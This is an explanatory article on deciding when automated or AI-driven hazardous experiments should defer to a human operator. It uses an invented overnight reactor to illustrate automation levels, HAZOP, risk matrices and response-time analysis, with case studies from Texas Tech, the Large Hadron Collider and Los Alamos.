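# When autonomous or remote systems should defer to a human operator in hazardous experiments

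## What it means for an automated experiment to defer to a person

An automated experiment defers when it passes a decision to a person. The decision can be large, such as whether to begin a series of runs, or small, such as whether to keep heating a vessel whose temperature has drifted by two degrees. Machines have carried out laboratory steps for decades, and software now also chooses many of those steps. Where the materials can burn, poison or explode, someone must decide beforehand which choices the software may make alone and which it must leave to a person.

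King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces the direct control of laboratory equipment by an AI system to work by Jan Żytkow and colleagues in 1990. Adam, a robot that King and his collaborators built, later formed hypotheses about yeast genes and ran experiments to test them. Its successor, Eve, searched for drug candidates. The newest such systems are AI agents, which are language models (programs that learn from text and produce text) with tools that, in this setting, let them send requests to laboratory equipment.

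In a hypothetical case, an AI agent is searching for the best conditions for an exothermic (heat-releasing) reaction in a 100-millilitre reactor with a cooling jacket. It makes 12 runs a night in an empty building, with a chemist on call at home. The runs form a campaign, a series with one objective and one set of limits. If the mixture warms faster than expected at three in the morning, what may the agent do before it wakes the chemist?

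### Automation, autonomy and remote operation

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human used to carry out. Because this definition is so broad, writers on laboratories distinguish autonomy from other automation. Le Houx (2026), in *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments*, reserves "autonomy" for systems that decide which tasks to execute based on feedback. His example is a robotic sample changer running at 100 hertz, which is highly automated but has no autonomy if it follows a rigid script. If a sample degraded halfway through, the scripted system would keep measuring it. The distinction is less clear for simple devices such as thermostats, which also respond to what they measure, but Le Houx classes feedback on a single number as automation.

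Remote operation is control of equipment by a person at a distance. It is easy to confuse with autonomy because the room may be empty in both cases, but a remote operator still makes the decisions, while an autonomous system makes them itself. Suppose the chemist opens the feed valve of the hypothetical reactor from an office across town, watching through a camera. She controls every step and is too far away for a fire to reach her. If a technician instead refills a supply bottle beside the reactor while the agent picks the next temperature, the experiment is running autonomously even though someone is in the room and exposed to its hazards.

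*Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026) describes trials at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California in which operators remotely cleared staged laboratory faults. The operators decided what to do and carried it out with a six-axis robot arm, which they steered with a 3D mouse while watching video from a camera on its wrist. In one fault a vial transfer had halted midway, in another a vial holder was missing, and in the hardest the operator had to tilt the arm and pick up a dropped vial. The trials were small and mainly compared ways of steering, so they are evidence that remote recovery is feasible, but they provide little evidence of how well people judge a hazardous fault through a camera.

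Distance also causes delay, which engineers have long handled through supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and receives reports while a computer at the equipment makes the fast corrections. The machine may run continuously while the person occasionally checks and adjusts it, or it may carry out one instruction, report, and wait for the next. Either way, a slow connection delays only the instructions. In the hypothetical reactor, a local controller holds the jacket temperature, and the agent and the chemist only set the target.

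### From a sentence to a moving pump

A self-driving laboratory joins automated equipment to software that chooses the next experiment from earlier results. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*, list three components: the instruments, the AI that designs the experiments, and orchestration software that coordinates the two and stores the data. King describes the cycle in seven steps: the system represents what it currently knows, selects an experiment, translates it into an executable protocol, runs the protocol on the equipment, collects and analyses the data, updates its model, and starts again. For the invented reactor, the model might relate yield to temperature and feed rate, and by morning the agent has completed the cycle 12 times. A self-driving laboratory must both select the experiments and interpret the results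 itself, so a robot working through a chemist's list is only laboratory automation.

Several related terms overlap with this one. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) distinguishes robotic laboratories, which repeat predefined operations, from self-driving ones. It uses "dark laboratories" for those that aim to run for sustained periods and handle faults, and "agentic" for systems that turn a scientific goal into plans and tool calls. The invented reactor is a self-driving laboratory with an agentic front end, and it should also handle faults like a dark laboratory because it runs all night in an empty building. People still have work to do in all of these laboratories. *Automating Care by Self-maintainability for Full Laboratory Automation* (2025) calls this work "care", which includes refilling consumables, maintaining equipment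 and solving unexpected problems.

In a cloud laboratory, a researcher or an AI agent sends instructions over a network to somebody else's facility, which performs the experiment. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, points out that intruders could exploit this separation to inject commands, and reports that platforms such as Emerald Cloud Lab respond with identity checks, encryption and a comparison of each command with the experiments they have authorised. The separation also makes deferral harder, because it may not be obvious whether the system should ask the remote user, who knows the experiment, or the facility's staff, who know the room.

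An AI agent produces text, and several layers of software stand between that text and a motor. In the architecture that *Safe-SDL* describes, a language model at the planning level writes an abstract plan. An orchestration level breaks the plan into elementary actions and tracks which equipment and supplies are available, and an execution level drives the hardware in real time. The instruction "Transfer 10 microlitres from vessel A to vessel B" takes six movements in the framework's pipetting sequence, forward along three axes and back again. Each movement has its own speed profile, acceleration limit and positional bounds, none of which are in the instruction. Agents of this kind already work on large machines. Le Houx cites one at the Advanced Light Source, an X-ray facility in California, that turns plain-language requests into control scripts for accelerator physics.

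Errors can enter at every translation. As King notes, software may compile a valid design wrongly for a particular instrument, and a robot may issue the right command but physically fail to carry it out. A correctly written instruction can also be chemically dangerous, a mismatch that *Safe-SDL* calls the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap" and tries to close with technical safeguards between plan and hardware. For example, the agent might ask the invented reactor's pump to deliver in one minute an amount whose heat the jacket needs thirty minutes to remove. The units are right and the pump can do it. What the system shows a person when it asks for approval therefore matters, because a chemist can approve the written instruction without checking the feed rate that the software derives from it.

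### Four forms of deferral

A system can defer by asking first, offering a veto, handing over control, or stopping and waiting. You can tell these apart most quickly by what happens if the person never answers.

When the agent must ask first, a hotter run does not start until the chemist approves it. With a veto, the agent announces that the run will begin in ten minutes, and it begins unless she stops it, so it will go ahead if she is asleep. The two messages on her phone might differ by only a few words. A handover gives the person direct control of the valves or the robot arm, as in the Livermore trials. An unanswered handover can leave nobody in charge unless the machine keeps control until the person confirms taking it.

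An automated experiment can stop and wait without an answer from the operator, provided that the equipment has a safe state, a condition in which it can wait without harm. For the hypothetical reactor, this is probably a state with the feed closed and the coolant still running, because if everything were switched off, the material already in the vessel would go on reacting without stirring or cooling. The state is safe only for as long as the coolant lasts.

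Engineers often describe the person's position relative to the control loop instead. With a human in the loop, the system cannot proceed until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it proceeds while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, it proceeds and nobody can intervene, though someone may read the log the next day. Asking first puts the chemist in the loop, and a veto puts her on it. Usage varies, however. Le Houx applies "in-the-loop" to an arrangement in which the system proposes changes of strategy and the operator can veto significant deviations. A claim that an experiment has a human in the loop is therefore of little use unless the reader also knows whether the experiment would have gone ahead without that person.

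### Levels of automation

Scales for such arrangements date back to the 1970s, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank defined ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before it acts.

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) kept the scale but applied it separately to four functions of a system: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. In the invented reactor, gathering information is highly automated because the sensors log temperatures without human help. Analysis is also highly automated if software fits the yield model and flags odd readings. Deciding is in the middle of the scale if the agent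 recommends each new set of conditions and the chemist approves it. Acting is highly automated because pumps and heaters then run the sequence unaided. The chemist could make the decisions herself while the sensors still log temperatures, or let the agent decide but open the valve by hand.

Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model as a basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far, and they warned that automation changes human work rather than merely replacing it. In the reactor example, a chemist who no longer follows the readings knows less about the run when a request for approval arrives. The model may not be able to predict how much less. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, a fellow human-factors researcher, agreed with him that models of this family may fail to describe how operators of complex systems behave, and that the models' predictions differ from real-life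 observations. The four functions are still useful for recording who does what, but they are a poor guide to how well the person will do it.

Proposals for self-driving laboratories have mostly gone back to a single ladder. *Safe-SDL* has six levels, which the table applies to the invented reactor.

| Level in Safe-SDL | What people do | In the invented reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | Keep full control, with AI as adviser | The agent suggests a temperature and the chemist sets it |
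| 1, assisted | Approve each step | The chemist approves every addition and every change of heating |
| 2, human on the loop | Monitor continuously while the AI executes | Runs proceed while the chemist watches the screen |
| 3, bounded autonomy | Stand by while the system works inside strict limits | Twelve runs overnight within fixed limits, with the chemist on call |
| 4, supervised autonomy | Check periodically over extended operation | Weeks of campaigns, which the chemist reviews at intervals |
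| 5, full autonomy | Nothing | No counterpart: the framework calls this level unachievable at present |

The ladder is useful shorthand, but the framework it comes from has no deployment results of its own yet. Its level numbers also don't match those on other ladders. A system that selects and runs experiments inside a predefined domain is at Level 3 on this ladder and on King's six-level scale, but at Level 4 in *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025). Wu and colleagues place A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic materials, at level IV of five, whereas Le Houx says it has demonstrated Level 5, full autonomy, on his own scale.

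Agreement on the numbers would not cure the main trouble, which is that one level for a whole laboratory averages over decisions that have nothing in common. On a single night the invented reactor might choose its temperatures without asking, need approval for any new material, and leave the emergency cooling to a device that neither the agent nor the chemist can overrule. Calling that "Level 3" hides the part that matters for safety. King asks for autonomy to be reported separately from reliability and from risk, which helps, since a very capable system may run under close supervision precisely because its failures would be serious. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) proposes adding a ratio to the level:

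R_H = N_gate / N_decision

Here N_gate is the number of points at which a human must intervene and N_decision is the number of consequential decisions in the workflow. If each of the 12 runs involves five such decisions and the agent must ask before starting each run, the ratio is 12/60, or 0.2. The ratio can distinguish two laboratories with the same nominal level. But a reactor whose agent had to ask only about the rinse between runs would also score 0.2, so the ratio does not show whether the agent must ask before the dangerous decisions.

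### The order of the task

Authority therefore has to be assigned separately for each decision. The first step is to list the decisions in the experiment and the harm each could do. Adding who or what may make each decision turns this list into an authority table. The next step is to determine how much time is available to respond. The process safety time is the interval between a failure and the harmful event if nothing intervenes. If a person cannot respond within that time, asking them does not protect against the harm.

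If there is time for a person to review the decision, the next question is whether people or the machine judge that kind of decision better, because deferring to someone with worse judgement gains nothing. The risk that a review removes must then be weighed against the scientific value lost through the delay. Some decisions need a person's approval regardless of the result, and it is best to decide which ones before anyone is in a hurry.

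The laboratory sets an operating envelope, the range of conditions within which the system may act without asking, and escalation signals, the measured conditions that make it stop and ask. It builds the limits into the equipment, partly as interlocks, devices that block or stop an action independently of both the AI agent and the operator. It arranges the reviews so that the chemist reads the fortieth request as carefully as the first. It then tests the whole arrangement, including what happens when the operator doesn't answer, before giving the system more to decide.

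## Listing the decisions in an experiment and rating their hazards

Most experiments involve the same eight decisions: which question to ask, which conditions to use, when to start the run, whether to change settings during it, how to respond to a fault, whether to restart afterwards, how to dispose of the material, and whether to accept the result. In an ordinary laboratory, one chemist may make all eight, often without noticing that some of them are decisions. Different people and programs can make them in an automated laboratory, and if nobody has written a decision down, it can be made by whichever person or program acts first.

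Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, report a case where the division of authority was explicit but incomplete. Their agent worked with an instrument that analysed samples from a plate of 28 small reactions. Chemists prepared the plate and approved the limits of the campaign. The agent then chose the order of the measurements, flagged failed samples, and ranked the reaction conditions. About twenty minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every sample to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface could not amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went directly into the campaign record without passing through the approval step. Nothing dangerous followed, but the list of decisions should include changing a limit as well as setting one.

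How finely to split the list is a matter of judgement, but a reasonable rule is to give two versions of a decision separate rows if their hazards differ. For example, choosing a temperature between two the agent has already tried would get a different row from choosing one hotter than any it has tried, even though the agent sends the same kind of request for both.

Rating the invented reactor's hazards requires more detail, so this example assumes that the glass vessel stands in a ventilated enclosure. A pump feeds one ingredient into another over thirty minutes while a stirrer mixes them and coolant in the jacket carries away the heat. Each run takes an hour, so the reactor completes 12 runs from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. After each run, a second pump empties the vessel into a waste bottle that all 12 runs share. A technician fills the supply bottles in the evening and removes the waste in the morning.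 The reactor operates 250 nights a year, completing 3,000 runs.

### What to record about each decision

Severity is the worst harm that could credibly follow from a wrong decision, and likelihood is how often that harm would occur over a stated period. The period matters because automation multiplies the number of runs. A chemist who carries out a reaction 100 times a year might wait ten years to see a fault that occurs once in 1,000 runs. The hypothetical reactor would produce the same fault about three times a year, even though each run is no more dangerous.

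A decision is reversible if someone can undo it before harm occurs. The chemist can cancel a planned temperature, but she can't take back an ingredient already in the vessel. The record of who is exposed should cover the whole day. The building is empty at night, which protects people from the reactor, but the technician still handles the waste at seven in the morning, and firefighters would enter the room if there were a fire.

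Novelty is how far the decision goes beyond what the laboratory has already tried. It needs its own entry because it affects how much to trust the other ratings. The last entry is how soon harm would follow, which sets the process safety time.

### Finding what can go wrong

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a common method in the chemical industry for finding how a process can fail. A small team works through the process on paper. The team needs people who know the chemistry, the equipment and, in an automated laboratory, the control software. One member leads and keeps the record.

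The team first divides the process into parts, such as the feed line, the vessel, the cooling circuit and the waste line. For each part it writes down the intention, for example that the feed line delivers a stated volume over thirty minutes. It then combines a property of that part, such as flow, temperature or timing, with a series of guide words: no, more, less, reverse, as well as, part of, other than. For example, "more" and "flow" give the deviation "more flow". Teams often add the guide words early and late where the order of steps matters. For every deviation that could happen, the team lists the causes, the consequences if no safeguard works, the safeguards already in place, and any further action and who is responsible for it. Here are some lines from such a study of the invented reactor.

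| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence if nothing intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| No flow of coolant | A hose kinks or the coolant pump fails | Heat stays in the vessel and the mixture warms |
| More flow of feed | The agent requests too high a rate, or software converts the units wrongly | Heat appears faster than the jacket can remove it |
| Late stirring | The stirrer starts after the feed does | Unreacted material collects, then reacts all at once |
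| Reverse flow in the waste line | A valve stays open after emptying | Old waste enters the next run |
| Material other than intended | The technician swaps two bottles | An unplanned reaction |

Automated laboratories add causes of accidents that a traditional team might miss. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024), a perspective article by Leong and colleagues, compares these laboratories with other autonomous technologies, such as self-driving cars, and argues that safeguards must keep up as the laboratories take on more kinds of chemistry. It considers accidents ranging from near misses to catastrophic failures. Some hazards are mechanical, such as a mobile robot colliding with things or spilling what it carries. The robot's lithium battery is also a fire hazard.

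Other failures spread between the software and the equipment. *Safe-SDL* distinguishes AI errors that lead to physical harm from sensor failures that give the system wrong information about the laboratory. It also includes failures of communication and timing. In the invented reactor, a temperature probe that has slipped out of the liquid might read low, and the agent would then call for more heat. Each command would be correct given the reading. So for each deviation, the team should also ask whether the agent could cause it with a request that passes all the software checks, and whether the agent's own data would reveal it.

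The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, a case study of a 2010 accident, reproduces a chart from an industry handbook on hazard evaluation. The chart marks HAZOP as not recommended for research and development but recommended for pilot plants, which are small trial versions of a production process. This is probably because HAZOP is used to find departures from an intention, and in research the intention changes often. For research, the chart recommends what-if analysis, a looser method in which people who know the work ask questions such as "what if the stirrer stops?" and follow up the answers.

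A self-driving laboratory is somewhere between the two. The invented reactor's pumps, hoses and valves stay the same for 3,000 runs a year, while the conditions change every hour and the chemistry may change with each campaign. It makes sense to carry out a HAZOP on the equipment, repeat it after any alteration, and do a what-if analysis for each new reaction. Academic researchers can do this. The Board cites a university laboratory whose researchers learned to conduct HAZOP studies themselves.

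### Using a risk matrix, and its faults

HAZOP produces a long list of things that could go wrong, and a risk matrix, a grid of severity against likelihood, helps rank them. The laboratory first defines the categories, preferably with numbers, and decides whether each cell means proceeding, adding a safeguard, or not running the experiment. For each scenario, the team picks the worst credible consequence, estimates how often it would occur with the present safeguards, and finds the matching cell. If the cell calls for another safeguard, the team adds it and rates the scenario again. The invented laboratory uses these categories.

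| Score | Severity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lost run | Less than once in 1,000 years |
| 2 | Spill or damage inside the enclosure | Once in 100 to 1,000 years |
| 3 | Injury that heals, or damage outside the enclosure | Once in 10 to 100 years |
| 4 | Permanent injury, or a fire that spreads | Once in 1 to 10 years |
| 5 | Death | More than once a year |

Risk matrices are popular because they are quick to use and easy to read, but they have serious faults, some of them arithmetic. Each likelihood category covers a tenfold range, so an accident expected every 99 years gets the same score as one expected every 11 years, but a higher score than one expected every 101 years.

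Many laboratories multiply the two scores, which can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose a contained spill happens twice a year and costs $1,000 each time. Its score is 2 × 5 = 10, and its expected loss is $2,000 a year. Now suppose a permanent injury happens once in 200 years and the laboratory values avoiding it at $1 million. Its score is lower, 4 × 2 = 8, but its expected loss is higher, at $5,000 a year. The scores only show the order of the categories, so multiplying them has no clear meaning.

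Splitting an experiment into decisions can make a hazard seem rarer than it is. If the feed pump runs too fast once in five years, the event has a likelihood of 4. But if the team lists ten separate causes, each occurring once in 50 years, every row has a likelihood of 3. The ratings also don't show how sure the team was. A reaction that nobody has studied tends to get a 3 because 3 is in the middle of the scale, and it then looks the same as a reaction rated 3 from twenty years of records.

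Laboratories can fix some of the problems with risk matrices. They can define likelihood categories by frequency instead of by words such as "unlikely", which people interpret differently. They can assign an action to each cell by hand instead of multiplying likelihood by severity, add up the frequencies of causes that lead to the same accident, and have two people rate each hazard separately before comparing their ratings. Where a rating is little better than a guess, a range ("2 to 4") shows the uncertainty better than a single number.

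For the severe scenarios it's better to leave the matrix and estimate the frequency. One common method, layer of protection analysis, starts with how often the initiating fault occurs and multiplies by the probability that each safeguard fails. If the pump runs too fast once in ten years, an interlock fails to stop it one time in 100, and a pressure relief device fails one time in ten, the accident frequency is

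0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 per year

or once in 10,000 years. The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. An agent that sets the feed rate and also watches the thermometer for trouble doesn't count as an extra layer, since one bad temperature reading could cause the fault and hide it.

### Why quantity and novelty change a rating

A hazard rating can become wrong without anyone deciding to take a greater risk, as the explosion at Texas Tech University shows. In 2010 two graduate students there were making and testing an explosive compound in batches of 50 to 300 milligrams. The professors in charge had set a limit of 100 milligrams, but only by word of mouth, and none of the students whom the U.S. Chemical Safety Board interviewed knew of a strict limit. The tests needed more material than one batch supplied, and the students worried that separate batches would differ,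 so they decided to make about 10 grams at once, a hundred times the limit.

They did not consult the professors, and no written rule required them to. They had found that small amounts did not ignite or explode on impact when wet, and assumed the larger amount would behave the same way. The senior student wetted about half of the product and broke up its clumps in a mortar, then took off his goggles and walked away. When he came back to stir it once more, it detonated. He lost three fingers, burned his hands and face, and injured an eye.

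Quantity mainly affects severity, so a row that lists "make the compound" without an amount can't be rated. After the accident, a safety review board for the research programme recommended a maximum of 500 milligrams, based on US Navy guidelines under which that amount could injure someone but not permanently. The Texas Tech professors would not accept that much risk and set their limit at 50 milligrams.

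In a heat-releasing reaction, quantity also affects how easily the heat escapes. Doubling a vessel's width while keeping its shape multiplies its volume by eight but its wall area by only four, so each millilitre has half as much cooled surface. Automation also tends to gather material in places people don't think of as part of the experiment. The invented reactor holds 100 millilitres, but its supply bottle must hold enough for 12 runs, and its waste bottle collects what is left from all of them.

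Novelty mostly affects how far existing evidence can be relied on. The students had evidence about wet samples, but only from much smaller amounts than the one they made. In *Mining the Chemical Literature to Support Lab Risk Assessments*, Stuart (2023), a chemical hygiene officer, writes that laboratory work is hard to assess because it is often new, and that the literature chemists use to develop their procedures describes the risks poorly. A sensible response is to rate an untested condition as more hazardous than the most similar tested one until a small trial shows otherwise.

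The laboratory should measure a run's novelty from the last conditions that a person reviewed, not from the previous run. This is especially important for an agent that searches for better conditions, because it has good scientific reasons to leave the familiar range and can do so in small steps. Suppose that each of the night's 12 runs is two degrees hotter than the last. By morning the reactor is 24 degrees hotter than when it began. Under the rule of thumb that reactions double in speed with every ten degrees, it is producing heat about five times as fast, even though no single step looked like a new experiment.

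The Board found that students needed no permission to change an experiment, even to increase a quantity by an amount they judged small, and that the professors' involvement depended on the students knowing when to ask. An agent told to "consult the chemist about significant changes" must likewise judge which changes are significant. A written threshold, such as 100 milligrams, removes that judgement from the student or agent.

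The group had also had a warning from an earlier incident, when a student used the wrong units and made 30 grams of an energetic material. A professor immediately divided it into smaller quantities. The student who was later injured saw this happen, but nobody reported it outside the research groups. Such near misses are some of the best evidence a laboratory has about how likely an accident is, and an automated system can log them without anyone having to admit a mistake.

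### What an AI assessor can add

Software that keeps an agent within its permissions doesn't necessarily assess chemical hazards. In the campaign that Liu and colleagues ran, automatic checks refused or deferred 12 requests, for reasons such as a full instrument queue or a sample that was already waiting. They describe these checks as operational rather than chemical, since none tests whether a proposed experiment is dangerous. They suggest adding El Agente Seguro, an AI agent for chemical safety that Kang and colleagues presented in June 2026, which could assess the hazards before a person approves the campaign's limits. That is a good time to assess them, because nothing is in the vessel yet and the chemist has time to disagree. The combination is still only a proposal. Before relying on it, a laboratory would need to know how often El Agente Seguro misses hazards that experienced chemists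 catch.

*SciTrace* (2026) shows how such an assessor can work. Before an experiment, it gives a language model the proposed protocol, the tools the agent intends to use, relevant safety checks from a stored collection, and any warnings raised while the agent was forming its ideas. The model checks for hazardous materials, unsafe settings and misuse of equipment, with extra scrutiny if there were earlier warnings. It returns a risk level, the categories of risk, a justification and a recommended action. Carrying the warnings forward is useful because a plan can become dangerous over several steps that each look harmless. But a single risk level has the same defect as a single cell in a matrix, so a laboratory would do better to ask for severity, likelihood and novelty separately.

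An AI assessor is probably most useful for the tedious part of a HAZOP. Four parts of a reactor, six properties and seven guide words give 168 combinations. Many are meaningless, and a tired team will skip some of the meaningful ones. A language model can propose causes for all of them, and the team can then discard the meaningless ones. The model's hazard ratings deserve less trust. *Safe-SDL* reports significant safety failures by current models on a laboratory-safety test. A model trained on the chemical literature is also likely to share the gap that Stuart describes. If the same model plans and assesses the experiment, it may repeat its planning mistakes in the assessment.

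A laboratory could let such an assessor add hazards or raise ratings by itself, but require a chemist's agreement before it lowers a rating. Wrongly raising a rating wastes some time, whereas wrongly lowering one could injure someone. However, if the assessor raises every rating, chemists will stop reading its assessments.

### The invented reactor, rated

These ratings, like the reactor, are invented. They use the categories above and assume 3,000 runs a year, with a working temperature controller but no interlocks yet.

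| Decision | Severity | Likelihood | Can anyone undo it? | Who is exposed | Novelty | Harm follows within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question: seek the highest yield, with no limit on heat | 4 | 3 | Until the first run starts | Technician, firefighters | High | Hours to days |
| Conditions: hotter than any reviewed run | 4 | 3 | Until the feed starts | Firefighters | High | Minutes of the feed starting |
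| Start: first run after the bottles are refilled | 3 | 3 | Until the feed starts | Technician, if still in the room | Low | Minutes |
| Mid-run change: faster feed | 4 | 3 | No | Firefighters | Medium | Minutes |
| Fault: coolant stops during the feed | 4 | 4 | In part, by closing the feed | Firefighters | Low | Minutes |
| Restart: stirring resumes after the feed ran without it | 4 | 4 | No | Anyone sent to inspect | Medium | Seconds to minutes |
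| Disposal: a failed run goes into the shared waste | 4 | 3 | No | Technician | High | Hours |
| Result: the model accepts a yield from a bad sample | 1 | 5 | Yes, if the raw data survive | Nobody directly | Low | The next run |

Restarting a run is more dangerous than starting one, because the vessel may no longer contain only what the plan calls for. After a stirrer failure, for example, it may hold half an hour's worth of unreacted feed, and the obvious remedy of turning the stirrer back on sets off the reaction.

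Choosing hotter conditions and disposing of a failed run have the same severity and likelihood, but they should be handled differently. The agent can ask the chemist about the hotter temperature before anything enters the vessel, and the only loss from waiting is instrument time. Disposal can't be undone once the waste is mixed, and the person at risk is a technician who had no part in the decision and may not know that a run failed.

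The last row is more serious than it looks. In an ordinary laboratory, a bad reading mostly spoils a graph, and someone notices later. Here the yield model uses the reading to choose the next temperature, so a sample that failed at 2 a.m. can cause a hotter run at 3 a.m. The row therefore has the same severity as the decision the bad reading affects, which is a 4 in this table.

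## Checking whether a person can respond in time

The first test for each decision on the list is whether a person could make it and act on it before the harm occurs. This is possible only if the whole human response takes less time than the process safety time, which runs from the failure to the harm.

To estimate how much time an operator has after an alarm, Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, divide the distance to the danger point by the speed of approach:

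time available = (value at which harm occurs − value at which the alarm sounds) / rate of change

Suppose the coolant stops during the feed in the invented reactor. The mixture starts to warm by one degree a minute, and the vessel can't safely hold it once it is 26 degrees above its working temperature. At a steady rate that would take 26 minutes, but a warmer mixture reacts faster. If the rate of warming doubles with every ten degrees, the first ten degrees take about seven minutes, the next ten less than four, and the last six just over one, so the process safety time is 12 minutes. Akintoye and Harrow make the simple estimate first, then correct it with a simulation of the plant, which can account for this kind of acceleration.

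The time left to respond also depends on what triggers the alarm. A thermometer alarm set five degrees above the working temperature would sound about four minutes after the coolant stopped, leaving only eight minutes. A flow sensor in the coolant line would detect the failure almost at once, leaving nearly all 12.

### Adding up the human response

Akintoye and Harrow describe an operator's response as detecting the problem, understanding it, deciding what to do, and acting. A chemist at home also has to get to the controls first and wait for her action to take effect afterward. If the coolant fails at three in the morning, her response might look like this.

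| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| The alarm reaches her phone | 1 |
| She wakes and reads it | 5 |
| She opens the reactor's data on a laptop and works out what has failed | 10 |
| She drives to the laboratory | 25 |
| She closes the feed, and the mixture stops warming | 5 |
| Total | 46 |

She needs 46 minutes and has 12, so the response must be automatic. The last line of the table is easy to forget. After the feed closes, the ingredient already in the vessel keeps reacting and warming the mixture.

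If the chemist could close the feed from her phone, she would save the drive, but the response would still take 21 minutes. If she also had a written instruction to close the feed whenever this alarm sounded, she could skip the diagnosis and finish in 11 minutes. That leaves one minute to spare if she wakes promptly. But following that instruction requires no judgement, so a switch connected to the flow sensor could close the feed within a second, whether or not she heard the phone.

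Operators who are awake and on duty in a control room also need more time than designers tend to assume. EEMUA 191, an industry guideline on alarms, recommends allowing operators at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to a safety alarm. Akintoye and Harrow applied this minimum to three faults in a distillation unit at a chemical plant. In one, a valve at the top of the column closes and the pressure climbs from an alarm point of 0.9 bar towards a design limit of 5.3 bar. The time available was well below the minimum in all three cases, and they concluded that an alarm could not count as an effective layer of protection against any of these faults.

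### How much credit a human response earns

In layer of protection analysis, an operator's response counts for only a limited reduction in risk, even if it fits within the process safety time. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from the British safety regulator HSE, puts the risk reduction at up to 10 for the ordinary case, in which an alarm sounds and the operator takes the right action. This means the analyst assumes that the response fails at least one time in ten. Anyone who claims more than 10 must treat the arrangement as a safety instrumented system, which has to meet much stricter design and testing requirements under IEC 61511, an international standard for the process industries.

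Practice varies widely around that figure. According to *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), some companies give alarms no credit and others allow a factor of 100. ISA (2016), a professional society for automation engineers, describes a continuing debate over whether separate sensors, a dedicated alarm panel and certified electronics justify a higher figure. Many designers are uncomfortable with allowing one, with good reason. Those improvements make the alarm more likely to sound, but they do little if a chemist sleeps through it or misreads it.

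A second alarm doesn't justify a second factor of 10 either. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2017) notes that the method allows only one human layer of protection per scenario. If the hypothetical laboratory sends a temperature alarm and a flow alarm to the same phone, a flat battery would keep both from reaching the operator.

Suppose the coolant fails once every five years. If the chemist could respond in time, her response would reduce the accident frequency by a factor of 10, to once every 50 years. Since she can't, she gets no credit, and the frequency stays at once every five years. An automatic device that closes the feed and fails one time in 100 would reduce the frequency to once every 500 years, lowering the likelihood from 4 to 2 on the laboratory's own scale.

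### Automatic action at the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider is a particle accelerator in a ring-shaped tunnel 26.7 kilometres long at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. *Machine Protection and Operation for LHC* (Wenninger, 2016) gives the design energy of each of its two beams as 360 megajoules, the energy in 80 kilograms of explosives. *Obtaining a record luminosity production in the Large Hadron Collider in 2025* (Wenninger, Buffat and colleagues, 2026) reports that each beam stored 490 megajoules by 2025. A stray beam can destroy parts of the machine.

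Particles in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) travel round the ring in 89 microseconds. *Fast Failures in the LHC and the future High Luminosity LHC* (2020) describes almost 4,000 monitors that detect particles leaving the beam and can trigger a beam dump within 80 microseconds of a critical loss. Magnets then deflect the beam into a carbon block. The beam may take about three turns, or 270 microseconds, to leave the ring after an interlock triggers the dump. A very alert operator needs a fifth of a second to press a button, and in that time the beam would go round more than 2,000 times.

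Some failures happen too fast even for the automatic system. *Machine Protection, Interlocks and Availability* (2017) describes a class of ultra-fast failures that develop in less than three turns, for instance while operators are injecting a beam. Nothing can detect these and remove the beam in time, so blocks of absorbing material must already be in place close to the beam's path. The equivalent for a chemical reactor might be a pressure relief device or a smaller vessel.

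People at the collider make the decisions that can wait. A panel of protection specialists decides how quickly to raise the beam intensity and what experience the operators need before each step. In 2010 the panel planned to reach 1 to 2 megajoules, run there for four weeks, and hold an external review before going above 10 megajoules. This gradual approach was still in use in 2026. CERN's *Accelerator Report* (2026) describes a restart that March with four bunches of particles per beam, which operators were to increase to more than 2,400 over the following weeks.

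The panel also rules on changes to the monitors' thresholds. An authorised expert must sign each change digitally, and the equipment rejects settings without a valid signature. After every dump, injection stays blocked until software has collected and analysed the data and the operators have signed off. If the software finds a critical problem, only a protection expert can release the machine. Experiments above the safe intensity need a written plan, and Wenninger reports that reviewing these plans often exposed impossible steps. Minutes from August 2024 record the panel's concern that the schedule for one special test left too little time to validate the protection (CERN, 2024). One proposal was to split the test in two.

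In 2012 the automatic system ended about two thirds of the high-intensity fills, and about 14% of all dumps came from faults in the protection equipment itself. A false dump delays data-taking by a few hours, since the operators need at least 1.8 hours to resume it. An electrical fault in 2008 damaged 53 magnets and kept the collider out of use for more than a year, so CERN could accept many false dumps.

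### Moving people away at Los Alamos

If no action is fast enough to protect someone beside the equipment, the only remaining option is to move the person away. In the 1940s, physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico assembled pieces of nuclear material by hand to measure how close they came to a self-sustaining chain reaction. Harry Daghlian died after an accident on 21 August 1945. Nine months later, a component slipped while Louis Slotin was working on another assembly. The Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident* reproduces an account in which Slotin knocked the two halves of the assembly apart with hardly an instant's hesitation. He responded about as fast as a person can, but he had already received a fatal radiation dose, the highest of anyone in the room.

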